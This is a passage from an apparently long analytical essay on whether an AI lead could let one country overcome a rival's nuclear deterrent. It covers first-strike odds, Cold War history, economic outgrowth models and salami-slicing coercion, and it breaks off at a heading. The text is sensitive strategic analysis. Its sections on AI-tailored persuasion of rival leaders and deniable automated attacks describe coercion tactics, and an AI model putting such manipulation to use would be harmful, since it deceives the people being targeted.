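The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI could improve military deception enough to act as a "fog of war machine". Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this view with the expectation that AI will make the battlefield transparent. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that any lead in finding hidden forces might be brief, and hard to measure while it lasted. Uncertainty could make a first strike less tempting, but it could also encourage arms races and more aggressive spying.

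Lieber and Press think nuclear weapons are much harder to hide now than they were a few decades ago. But they accept that many countries could make their forces far safer with enough time and motivation, and they expect the most powerful countries to keep arsenals that can survive. They worry mainly about poorer countries with small arsenals, such as North Korea. Their view of the great powers is closer to Winter-Levy and Lalwani's than it first appears.

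Winter-Levy doesn't find any of this very reassuring, because some of the steps that protect an arsenal, such as letting junior officers order a launch, also make an accident more likely.

### Would a leader take the gamble?

Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, and even one who did would have to order an attack with hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons, knowing that a mistake could destroy American cities. Winter-Levy adds that leaders have a clear idea of what nuclear war would be like, but know much less about what would happen if a rival won the AI race, or how bad it would be.

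This argument is convincing for a leader who can wait in peacetime, but less convincing in a war. Lieber and Press argue that a country losing a conventional war to a stronger enemy has strong reasons to use nuclear weapons to force a stalemate, as NATO planned to do against the Soviet Union for about three decades. The stronger side knows this, and might strike first because it expects a nuclear attack anyway. In an essay on Korea, Press (2022) judges that the United States would be most likely to use nuclear weapons there after North Korea had used nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

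Suppose a president believes Russia may be about to launch all its warheads. A 95 percent effective first strike would leave Russia with 90 warheads instead of 1,796. If the president considers only the expected number of incoming warheads, striking first looks better once the chance of a full Russian attack exceeds 5 percent. That threshold is far too low, because the first 90 warheads would do a large share of the damage, and a president who was wrong about Russia's plans would have caused the catastrophe. Still, the calculation shows why fear of an attack could lead a president to accept a strike that would be absurd in peacetime.

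A leader could also be overconfident. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and to judge it accurately only with experience. He cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training. Leaders who made the same mistake might attack a rival that could still retaliate, so deterrence could fail even if the rival's second-strike capability survived.

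### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and it stayed far ahead in numbers through the 1950s. It never used this advantage to attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy argues that American leaders held back because they didn't want another war, didn't want the world to see them as the aggressor, and didn't think the public would tolerate an attack.

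American officials did consider preventive war. In 1949 a military committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would do enormous damage but wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. NSC-68, a 1950 strategy paper for President Truman, considered a preventive war and rejected it, partly for the same reason and partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace, and the administration disowned his speech. Eisenhower's government discussed preventive war again and formally rejected it in 1954.

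Moral objections were only one reason for restraint. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and its planners doubted that an attack would win the war. We can't tell from this restraint whether Truman would have refused an attack that was sure to succeed.

In another respect, the precedent is stronger than it looks. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons until 1949, so the United States could have attacked it without risking nuclear retaliation. Leaders today would be risking their own cities, so they should be more reluctant to attack than Truman was.

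The 1950s are probably a better comparison, because the United States might then have been able to destroy the Soviet nuclear force. Lieber and Press think that a disarming strike had become impossible by the mid-1960s. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that if the United States had acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, while the Soviets still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to attack. In reality, new weapons arrived slowly enough for both sides to adjust.

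The monopoly also did little for American diplomacy. For example, it didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. But all of this evidence comes from one democracy and two presidents, so it shows that a country can decline to use a large nuclear advantage, not that most governments would.

### The nuclear taboo

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a "nuclear taboo", a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, not just unwise. A leader who felt bound by it might refuse to launch a first strike even if it was certain to work.

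The strength of the taboo is hard to judge because leaders have also had practical reasons for restraint. In a survey experiment published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear use, and that their views depended mostly on how useful the weapons would be. If leaders think the same way, a technology that made nuclear strikes more effective would also make them more acceptable. But leaders might be more cautious than survey respondents because they would have to face the consequences.

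More accurate weapons could weaken the taboo by killing fewer people, as Pimpale also expects. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) identifies better accuracy and better sensors as the two main threats to nuclear arsenals. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary of that article for the Belfer Center, estimates that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance now. Lieber and Press think some strikes with smaller warheads could produce almost no fallout.

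The improvement is large, but it doesn't guarantee that a strike would destroy every silo. An attack on 200 silos with one warhead each would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and would leave about 20 today. Two warheads per silo would leave about two intact today, if the warheads' failures were independent.

Smaller warheads would also make the attacker less confident of destroying its targets. Lieber and Press themselves argue that nuclear weapons are better than conventional ones for this task because a larger blast leaves more room for error, particularly against a launcher that has moved. An attacker who chose smaller warheads to save lives would give up some of that margin.

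The physicist Alvin Saperstein objected in 2018 that nothing in Lieber and Press's argument threatened missile submarines, which could still retaliate devastatingly. In the same exchange of letters, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT replied that accuracy matters mainly against silos, and that only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in them. That point is weaker now, since China has been building about 350 silos. Carr and MacDonald also complained that Lieber and Press listed improvements in sensors without comparing them with improvements in hiding. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues objected more narrowly that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American submarines were becoming vulnerable.

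Lieber and Press replied that the US Navy had successfully trailed Soviet missile submarines. They also noted that many countries keep aircraft, mobile missiles and command posts in hardened shelters, which accurate weapons could destroy. The Soviet example is a good reason not to assume submarines will always be safe. But it is much weaker evidence about American submarines, because the Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

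Even if the critics are wrong, accuracy reduces deaths in the country under attack but does not protect the attacker's cities from a surviving submarine. Leaders might have fewer moral objections to a first strike and still have the same reason to fear retaliation.

### Governments that would accept more loss

Leaders may disagree about how much damage is unacceptable. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests, in the author's comments below the essay, that a government needs a smaller advantage if it cares less about losing its people. A democratic United States would have to be almost sure of escaping harm, while an authoritarian state might accept heavy losses for long-term security. Automation could make such losses easier to accept, because a government that no longer needed people to run its factories or fight its wars could lose cities without losing much of its power.

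Horowitz also expects autocracies to take more risks with AI in their nuclear systems, because they distrust their own soldiers and want fewer people between the leader and a launch. But taking those risks is different from being willing to start a nuclear war, which an autocrat who fears losing power may be especially afraid to do. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a restrained US foreign policy, says that Russia and North Korea seem willing to run great risks, but neither could plausibly gain a decisive lead in AI. China could, but it stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which suggests that its government doesn't want to gamble with them.

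Leaders do sometimes attack a nuclear power's forces. In 2025 Ukraine used drones to destroy Russian strategic bombers, although Russia had long warned that a conventional attack on such forces could provoke a nuclear response. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats the operation as part of a wider failure of deterrence. But it is limited evidence of such a failure, because Ukraine was already fighting off an invasion and the strikes left nearly all of Russia's nuclear weapons intact.

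A leading country might also get what it wanted without attacking, if its rival believed the leading country could win a nuclear war. Supporters of damage limitation make a version of this argument when they say that American threats become more credible if an enemy believes the United States could limit the damage to itself.

A first strike is hard to test, which makes the threat of one less believable. The leading state could claim to have found all its rival's submarines, but proving it would show the rival what to fix. The rival might also doubt that the leading state would risk even one city over the dispute. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power and still can't make it do much that it doesn't want to. North Korea's weapons are probably easier to destroy than those of any great power, so this is fairly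 good evidence that a state with a small and vulnerable arsenal can resist coercion. North Korea's example doesn't show how a government would react to a rival that seemed able to intercept nearly everything it launched.

### Very fast progress and temporary windows

Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that very fast AI progress could change their conclusion. If AI progress gives one country a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt, the rivals could be vulnerable for a while. That could happen if AI improved from below human level to far above it within months, or if a government was slow to respond. The Soviet Union, for example, was slow to make its submarines quieter between the 1960s and the 1980s, though Winter-Levy doesn't think the United States was ever close to being able to disarm it completely.

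The most dangerous advantage might be one that the rival couldn't see. If AI made much better use of data the United States already collects, China might not know that its launchers had become easier to find. But China would notice millions of underwater sensors or a huge missile defense system. A hidden breakthrough could therefore help the United States find weapons, but not intercept the ones it missed.

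Winter-Levy expects some obstacles to remain even if AI improves overnight. The laws of physics would still apply, and armed forces would still need time to test new systems, change their plans and prepare thousands of steps without alerting the rival. Geist argues that even extremely advanced AI may be unable to compute solutions to some of the problems. Winter-Levy isn't sure about that, and says nobody can know how long the political and institutional obstacles would last.

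Horowitz makes a similar concession. He considers AI built for specific tasks, not AGI, and his doubts about tracking launchers and submarines depend on batteries, communications and weapons improving at about the rate experts expect. If they improve faster, he thinks the danger grows. Expert forecasts are a weak basis for confidence here. In a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites, AI researchers estimated on average that AI would take about 45 years to do mathematical research, but it was doing so within nine.

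Fast progress could also worsen leaders' judgment. According to Horowitz, experience corrects overconfidence, but leaders would have little experience with systems that were only a few months old.

### Evidence about leaders

How governments use AI in conventional wars would be evidence of whether they would trust it in a nuclear one. Lalwani's skeptical president would be less plausible if commanders regularly attacked important targets based on an AI system's output without checking it against other intelligence, and more plausible if they kept asking for confirmation even after the system had been right for years.

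The case that deterrence would survive would also be weaker if a government with a large AI lead began to treat the loss of a few cities as acceptable. Signs might include official plans for winning a nuclear war with a great power, or serious preparations to keep the state and its industry running after losing its largest cities. It would be stronger evidence if a nuclear-armed country gave up territory because it believed a rival's claim of superiority, since this would show that a threat could work without the claim being tested.

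Evidence of restraint is harder to find, because leaders who reject a first strike usually do so in secret. NSC-68 advised Truman against a preventive war in 1950 but remained classified until 1975.

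## The case that a lead could prevail without disarming the rival

Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, but they can't make an economy grow, keep allies loyal or stop a stronger country from making one small demand after another. If AI let one country grow much faster than the rest, that country might dominate its rivals while their arsenals stayed intact. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) points out that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, for example, was a tool for commercial navigation, but it also exposed countries that had been safe from European navies.

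*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists three ways to overcome a nuclear deterrent. The first two, a disarming strike and a defense against retaliation, make up Pimpale's plan. In the third, which the essay calls "escalation management", the leading country weakens its rival in steps too small to justify nuclear war, or persuades the rival's leaders not to fight, so that they never decide to use the weapons they still have.

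### How escalation management would work

The leader would build an advantage and then use it to demand individual concessions. The essay's example is an American push for Taiwan's independence. The United States would gradually build overwhelming conventional forces, while its propaganda convinced the Chinese elite that a war over Taiwan would end in an embarrassing defeat. Deniable automated attacks would meanwhile slow China's industry and military research. Each success would widen the gap and make the next demand harder to refuse.

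A leading country could gain ground through steps too small to provoke nuclear retaliation, a tactic often called salami-slicing. A government that would retaliate against an invasion probably wouldn't risk its cities over a trade restriction or the loss of one ally. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a version without demands, in which a country could add computing power so gradually that its rival never saw a clear moment to intervene.

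Economic dependence would give the leader another way to pressure rivals. China has influence over North Korea partly because it controls much of the country's food imports. An AI leader might have similar influence over countries that relied on its machines and AI services. A country cannot credibly threaten nuclear war because a supplier stops selling to it.

### Could one country outgrow the others?

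All of this requires a very large gap in wealth and military strength. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the research organization Forethought asks whether AI could produce such a gap without aggression. It sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. Two countries that grow at the same steady rate stay the same size relative to each other. Forethought argues that this could change once AI and robots can do human work, because an economy could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger, so the largest economy would pull away. Forethought models this as

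Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. Suppose one country has 60 percent of world output and starts out growing at 30 percent a year, while everyone else together has 40 percent and starts at 20 percent. After three years the leader's output has risen tenfold and everyone else's has risen 2.5-fold, which gives the leader 86 percent. The formula reaches infinity about four months later, so it can only describe the period before physical limits take over.

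The leader needs more than half of world output for this to work, because countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter, so the rest of the world could in theory trade without it and outgrow it. Forethought thinks AI might raise the American share to about 70 percent, by analogy with Britain, whose share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A one-quarter share can't rise eightfold, but the estimate makes sense if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

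Forethought is least sure about the effect of other countries copying the leader's technology. Countries that are behind can adopt technology without inventing it, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would make a lot of money by helping, for example, German factories build robots, which would then be in Germany. To outgrow the rest of the world, the US government would have to block many sales its companies wanted to make. Forethought thinks it would most likely do so as part of a bloc of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries.

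A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that secrets will leak much less once AI systems do the research, because no human employee will know them. That would make spying harder, but a customer could still take an exported robot apart to learn how it works.

### The arithmetic of an industrial explosion

Military power depends on physical production, which could grow very quickly if robots built more robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how quickly, using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year without any new technology, or every 20 months if people consumed half of what it made. Today's economy can't grow this fast because new factories would lack workers.

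Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also estimate that the number of robots could initially double in about a year. They expect this to follow a one-time gain of perhaps tenfold from AI directing human workers. They then expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

Binder concludes that a two-year head start would give the leader four times its rival's production. The table shows how much that depends on the pace of growth, assuming the two countries start out equal and follow the same path two years apart.

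| Pace of growth | Leader's output compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| Doubling every four years | 1.4 times |
| Doubling every year | 4 times |
| Doubling every year at first, with the doubling time halving after every three doublings | About 45 times, after five and a quarter years |

The first row is closest to what Binder expects at the beginning, when there would be few robots and not enough machine tools to build more. He thinks electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand. A two-year lead would therefore be worth little at first. If the rival started with twice as much industry, every figure in the table would be half as large. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still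 win the industrial one.

They also suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. This can't be true in general. America's economy is fifteen times the size of Russia's, which is nearly four doublings, but American weapons are not 120 years ahead. The claim might hold for growth that comes from new inventions, but Binder's doublings come from building more of the same machines.

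Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The introduction to a forum copy objects that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables show what automated industry could do, not whether governments and investors would build it. Armed forces may also be slow to use the new wealth. According to *Engines of Power*, electricity took many decades to spread through their branches.

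### The stability-instability paradox

The idea that a country could use conventional superiority against a nuclear power is an old one in deterrence theory. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that two sides will be less inhibited about starting a conventional war if neither can disarm the other and both know it, an argument known as the stability-instability paradox. A large nuclear strike would be suicidal for either side, so the conventional balance matters almost as much as it did before nuclear weapons existed. An AI leader with much better conventional forces could then benefit from mutual assured destruction.

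Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, gives reasons to doubt that conventional superiority is enough to prevail over a nuclear-armed rival. NATO feared for decades that the Soviet Union and its allies would use their conventional superiority to invade Western Europe, but they never did. Kurita also argues that greater superiority is partly self-defeating, because a country facing total defeat has much less to lose, so using nuclear weapons becomes more rational for it as its enemy's conventional forces get stronger. An AI leader could probably win a limited war over an island, but the risk of nuclear attack would grow if it tried to win anything larger.

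The paradox can also help the weaker side. Pakistan has supported insurgents in India while relying on its nuclear weapons to discourage a full Indian response. A country that had fallen far behind in AI could harass the leader in the same way.

### What conventional threats have achieved

*Threading the Needle* (2025) examines 13 demands that one nuclear power has made of another since 1958, each backed by a threat of limited conventional success. Five worked. The article argues that such a threat succeeds only if the country making it can win while keeping the fighting limited and has a second-strike capability strong enough that the other side can't credibly threaten to escalate.

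India met both conditions in 1999, after Pakistani troops had occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. Indian forces retook key posts without crossing the line, and Pakistan agreed to withdraw the rest of its troops. In 2001, after militants attacked its parliament, India mobilized over 500,000 troops and demanded that Pakistan hand over 20 suspects and stop supporting insurgents. But India would have needed at least four to six weeks to seize even small areas of Pakistan. Pakistan made some promises, kept them only partly and never handed over the suspects.

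An AI lead could plausibly make more of these threats work by giving a country forces that can win quickly and precisely. But the successes the article studies closely were modest. In Kashmir and in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the losing side reversed something it had done only months earlier. Neither country gave up anything it had long held. The Soviet Union also got an American promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. These cases are poor evidence that a nuclear power would accept a long series of losses.

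### Where the nuclear threshold lies

The main problem with small demands is that nobody knows how many a rival will accept. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concedes that the decision to escalate can depend on domestic politics or a leader's personal honor. A leader might put up with a great deal and then react violently to something minor.

Leaders have misjudged how far a nuclear-armed rival would go. In April 1961 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev said that no Western statesman was stupid enough to go to war over West Berlin. By August, after a speech by President Kennedy, he was telling his allies that the United States might. Kennedy made the opposite mistake in 1962. He expected the Soviet Union to seize West Berlin if he attacked Cuba, but when a Soviet official suggested putting pressure on Berlin, Khrushchev told the official to keep such advice to himself.

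A country that relied on salami-slicing would have to judge correctly every time, and steps that each look safe can add up to a reckless policy. If, for illustration, each demand carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear war, 30 demands would carry a 45 percent chance (1 − 0.98^30).

Uncertainty also helps the defender. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and Duck of Minerva's *Doing the Stability-Instability Dance* uses it to explain why salami tactics are usually not worthwhile, because neither side can be sure that a small conflict will stay small. Delaney similarly argues that Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one of its aircraft shot down near a NATO country, but is still more careful than it would be if nothing could.

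The threshold can also move. A weaker state can deploy its nuclear weapons early in a crisis and let local commanders use them, which makes even a limited attack dangerous. A state that expects to grow weaker every year also has a reason to take risks now. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba to improve a weak position, since the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles and his threats over Berlin had failed. This led to one of the most dangerous crises of the Cold War.

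### Persuading the rival's leaders

The side with the lead might reduce these risks if its AI could predict or influence the rival's decisions. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects superhuman AI to be extremely persuasive and able to tailor its messages to each person. It tentatively concludes that this persuasion would work very well on someone with no AI help, but much less well on a leader with AI advisers, because the leader would trust the advisers more and the truth would usually support their advice.

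This is speculative. The essay's evidence is that recommendation algorithms already shape people's preferences, but choosing what to watch is very different from deciding whether to surrender territory. Officials also argue with each other, and if they discovered an attempt to manipulate them, they could become more hostile.

But AI advisers might not always help the rival hold out. In the Taiwan example, the message is that China would lose the war. If that were true, honest advice from China's own AI would confirm it. A country without good AI of its own might instead have to take advice from a foreign model it had reason to distrust.

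### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear powers

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* judges that the United States could probably not overcome China's deterrent by any of the three routes. China's own AI could advise its leaders, automate its factories and help develop new weapons. Even an uncertain deterrent would give China time to build a better one. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organizations and 32 percent for American ones. The United States would therefore find it hard to outgrow China unless it also kept China from getting enough chips.

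The essay argues that Russia is more vulnerable, despite its much larger arsenal, because it can barely compete in AI. If the United States and China automated their industries, Russia's economy and conventional forces would become obsolete, leaving it little influence beyond its nuclear weapons. China could prevent this by supplying Russia with chips and models. The essay also predicts that Russia would quickly lose its influence as an oil producer, but Binder thinks oil is the one resource that would truly run short in an industrial explosion. Russian oil might become more valuable for some years before other energy sources replaced it.

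The essay offers the Soviet Union as a precedent because it collapsed in 1991 without a military defeat. The essay attributes the collapse partly to an expensive arms race with a richer rival, though historians disagree about how much the race contributed. Oil prices also fell sharply in the 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms weakened the Communist Party's control, and nationalist movements pulled the republics apart. The collapse does show that a government with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons can lose its allies, lose much of its territory and finally cease to exist without using any of those weapons. But the Soviet Union's own citizens and allies caused most of these losses, and they were much harder to threaten with nuclear weapons than a foreign enemy would have been. Russia also kept the arsenal, and three decades later it invaded Ukraine despite American opposition.

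According to the essay, the smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to overcome because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them, and most depend more on other countries. This is convincing for a disarming strike, but less so for economic pressure. North Korea has learned to live in isolation and already resists far richer enemies, so an even larger gap in wealth may not change its behavior much.

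### Whether this would be a decisive strategic advantage

Forethought treats outgrowing the world as a route to a decisive strategic advantage, but growth alone would probably produce something weaker. A country with 90 percent of world output could set the terms of trade, win over its rivals' allies and defeat its rivals in most regional wars. But a rival with a working nuclear arsenal could still refuse to change its government, give up its territory or disarm. To have a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would need to be able to impose its will on that rival.

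Delaney separates a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let a country achieve its goals with negligible losses. A leading country willing to lose a few cities might have a decisive advantage without an overwhelming one. Most governments would not accept that loss, so for them a rival's intact arsenal rules out both.

A country could still turn economic dominance into a decisive advantage. It could wait for the rival's government to collapse, though the next government would probably inherit the weapons. Or it could spend its wealth on the sensors and interceptors needed to disarm the rival, in which case outgrowing the rival would be the first step toward disarming it. Forethought adds that a leader could make a temporary economic lead permanent by claiming most of the energy in the solar system, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth.

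Growth data would show the early stages of one country outgrowing its rivals. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares countries by AI investment, performance and adoption, which are better measures of an AI lead than of its economic effects. Binder prefers to measure growth by physical output rather than GDP, because prices in an automated economy would fall so far that GDP could mislead. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. If one country's robots and electricity supply began doubling every year or two while its rivals' did not, that would be a sign that it was outgrowing them.

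Evidence of coercion would have to come from extending a record like the one in *Threading the Needle* as the gap widened. A rise in successful demands about distant allies or recent provocations would fit the weaker kind of dominance. Demands about a rival's own territory, government or arsenal would be a much better test. North Korea is a good place to look because it is already so far behind.

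## Classified data and the limits of calculation

Whether a country with a large AI lead would have to settle for this slower kind of dominance depends on how many of its rival's weapons could survive a first strike. An analyst could in principle calculate that number, but Pimpale calls his analysis qualitative because governments classify much of the information needed for a full calculation, and an outsider would struggle to work out much of the rest.

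Some of the numbers also don't exist yet, such as the performance of a satellite that AI might help design in 2034. Pimpale's work therefore mostly describes what would have to become possible, and it gives little idea of how likely any of it is.

### What a full calculation needs

The method, called a nuclear exchange model, is old and public. The analyst estimates the chance that the attacker destroys each silo, launcher and submarine, then combines those chances to estimate how many weapons would survive. Cold War analysts used such models to show that neither superpower could disarm the other.

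The inputs are much harder to get. Leitenberg (2026), in a study of American counterforce weapons, lists reliability, accuracy, silo vulnerability and timing among the constraints on a first strike. Another is "fratricide", in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next.

| Input | Status for outsiders | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of silos, launchers and submarines | Partly public, partly estimated | Satellite images show silos, but not always which ones hold missiles |
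| Submarine noise | Secret | Outside estimates are rough and often old |
| Submarine patrol areas | Secret | Missile range and geography suggest only broad regions |
| Detection ranges at sea | Secret | Physics sets limits, but navies hide what their sensors achieve |
| Where mobile launchers go in a crisis | Secret | Peacetime exercises give only hints |
| Missile accuracy and reliability | Estimated | Governments keep most test results to themselves |
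| Silo hardness | Estimated | Outsiders don't have the exact designs |
| Fratricide | Estimated | The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1963 |
| Missile flight times | Public | They follow from physics, once the launch point is known |
| Decision times | Partly public, partly unknowable | Leaders themselves may not know how fast they would decide |
| Interceptor performance | Test results partly public, details secret | A real attack could differ greatly from a test |

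Governments have much better figures for their own weapons. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the American armed services calculate each weapon's reliability and its "circular error probable", the radius within which half the warheads should land. Planners use both to estimate how much damage an attack would do. The services also measure how likely crews are to receive a valid order and carry it out, but leave this out of the reliability figure. If a weapon were 90 percent reliable and its crew had a 95 percent chance of receiving and carrying out the order, the chance of a successful launch would be about 86 percent.

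A government knows far less about its rival than about itself. One expert warned in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2012), which advises Congress, that China publishes no official data on the size of its nuclear force, its delivery systems or its plans. For some questions, the theory is also undeveloped. Snyder (2024) found that the debate over whether accurate long-range conventional weapons threaten silos lacked a technical basis for analysis.

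### How small differences change the answer

Suppose a rival has three missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all three is 0.9³, or 73 percent, so at least one submarine survives 27 percent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

| Targets | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all | Chance that at least one survives |
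|---|---|---|---|
| 3 submarines | 90% | 73% | 27% |
| 3 submarines | 99% | 97% | 3% |
| 100 dispersed mobile launchers | 90% | 0.003% | 99.997% |
| 100 dispersed mobile launchers | 99% | 37% | 63% |
| 100 dispersed mobile launchers | 99.9% | 90% | 10% |

An attack on the submarines looks reckless at 90 percent and fairly safe at 99 percent, but even 99 percent isn't enough against the launchers. One surviving launcher would leave the rival with one missile, which the attacker's defenses might stop, while one surviving Chinese submarine would leave it with 12 missiles.

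To destroy a launcher, the attacker has to find it, track it until a weapon arrives, and have the weapon work and land close enough. If each of these four steps succeeds 97 percent of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only 89 percent of the time. To reach 99 percent overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.75 percent of the time. Outsiders can't estimate these chances precisely enough to tell the two cases apart.

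The table also assumes independence, meaning that success or failure against one target doesn't affect the chance of success against another. That is unrealistic, because an attacker would probably use many of the same sensors, software and plans against every submarine. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the rival has discovered how its submarines are tracked and quietly changed how they operate, so that the attacker misses all three. If the attacker otherwise has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, at least one submarine survives 8 percent of the time instead of 3 percent, and in most of those cases all three survive. Better weapons wouldn't reduce the 5 percent chance of missing all three.

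Linked failures can also make complete success more likely, if the estimate for each target already includes them. If a tracking system works against all 100 launchers nine times out of ten and against none of them the rest of the time, each launcher still has a 90 percent chance of being destroyed. But the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100, compared with 0.003 percent if the failures were independent, and a 10 percent chance of facing all 100.

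Whether a strike on a rival's nuclear forces would succeed depends mostly on how well the attacker can find hidden weapons and whether a single mistake by the attacker would let many of them survive. Outsiders can't know either. The attacker can learn a lot about its ability to find the weapons by tracking the rival's forces in peacetime. It knows much less about whether one mistake would let many survive, because the rival has a strong reason to hide a countermeasure until it needs one.

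### What open models have found

Researchers have still built useful models from public estimates. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) modeled an American first strike on Russia, the hardest case because Russia had the largest arsenal after the United States. They concluded that the United States was close to nuclear primacy and could conceivably destroy the long-range nuclear forces of both Russia and China.

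In a companion article in *Foreign Affairs*, they reported that the attack on Russia would still succeed if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than assumed, or only 70 percent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder. These checks make the result much more convincing for targets at known locations. But they don't test the most important assumption, that the attack surprises Russia while its forces are on normal peacetime alert. Pimpale calls several of the article's assumptions optimistic.

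Lieber and Press also expected the nuclear balance to keep shifting in America's favor, and described China's modernization as "glacial". China has since started building about 350 silos. A model that assesses current forces correctly can still be a poor guide to the next 20 years.

Glaser and Fetter (2016) asked whether the United States could limit the damage from a Chinese nuclear attack. China then had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, around 20 of them in silos. They estimated that if the United States knew where every silo was, there would be a 55 to 95 percent chance that none of the silo-based missiles would survive, and at least a 90 percent chance that no more than one would.

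This wide range comes from a small difference in the chance of destroying each silo. If the attacks are independent, a 55 percent chance of destroying all 20 requires about a 97 percent chance against each, and a 95 percent chance requires about 99.7 percent. Against 350 silos, the same per-silo chances would give from a 0.003 percent to a 41 percent chance of destroying them all. The attack would also need many more warheads. Glaser and Fetter's version could use 40 Minuteman missiles, two for each silo. At the same ratio, 350 silos would take 700 warheads, about 40 percent of those the United States has deployed.

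They were less confident about mobile missiles. They judged that China could win a competition with American counterforce weapons only if it armed many of its launchers, spread them over a large area and kept them from being tracked. Much would depend on how China operated its launchers in a crisis, which outsiders can't easily observe.

Even the damage a given number of warheads would do is uncertain. In the 1960s, American officials calculated that 200 one-megaton warheads would kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. They counted mainly the effects of blast. Researchers who later included fire found that about 70 such warheads could kill 20 percent of the Soviet population, and that 40 could kill the same share of Americans. The officials' error came from leaving out a major effect and had little to do with secrecy.

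Glaser and Fetter nevertheless firmly concluded that the United States should stop trying to preserve its ability to limit damage from a Chinese nuclear attack. They based this more on their view that the ability was worth little and made a crisis more dangerous than on their estimates of how many missiles would survive. Better classified data might therefore change those estimates but not their advice.

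In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese nuclear strategist Wu Riqiang modeled the same problem from China's side, estimating how well it could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. In every case, China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured". Wu concludes that China needed very little to feel that it could deter an attack.

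*Certainty of Uncertainty* describes China's strategy as "first strike uncertainty", in which China doesn't have to guarantee retaliation as long as its rival can't be confident of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons. Wu (2019) connects this to China's emphasis on the nuclear taboo and its preference for political control of its weapons over their survivability. He also thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical strength.

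China's experience suggests that a country can be safe from nuclear attack even if its arsenal looks vulnerable in a model. But the United States had little reason to attack China in 2000 or 2010, so China's safety in those years is weak evidence. An AI lead would also threaten China's strategy of relying on an attacker's uncertainty if it made the attacker more certain of the outcome, even if few additional Chinese weapons became vulnerable.

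### Secrets that came out later

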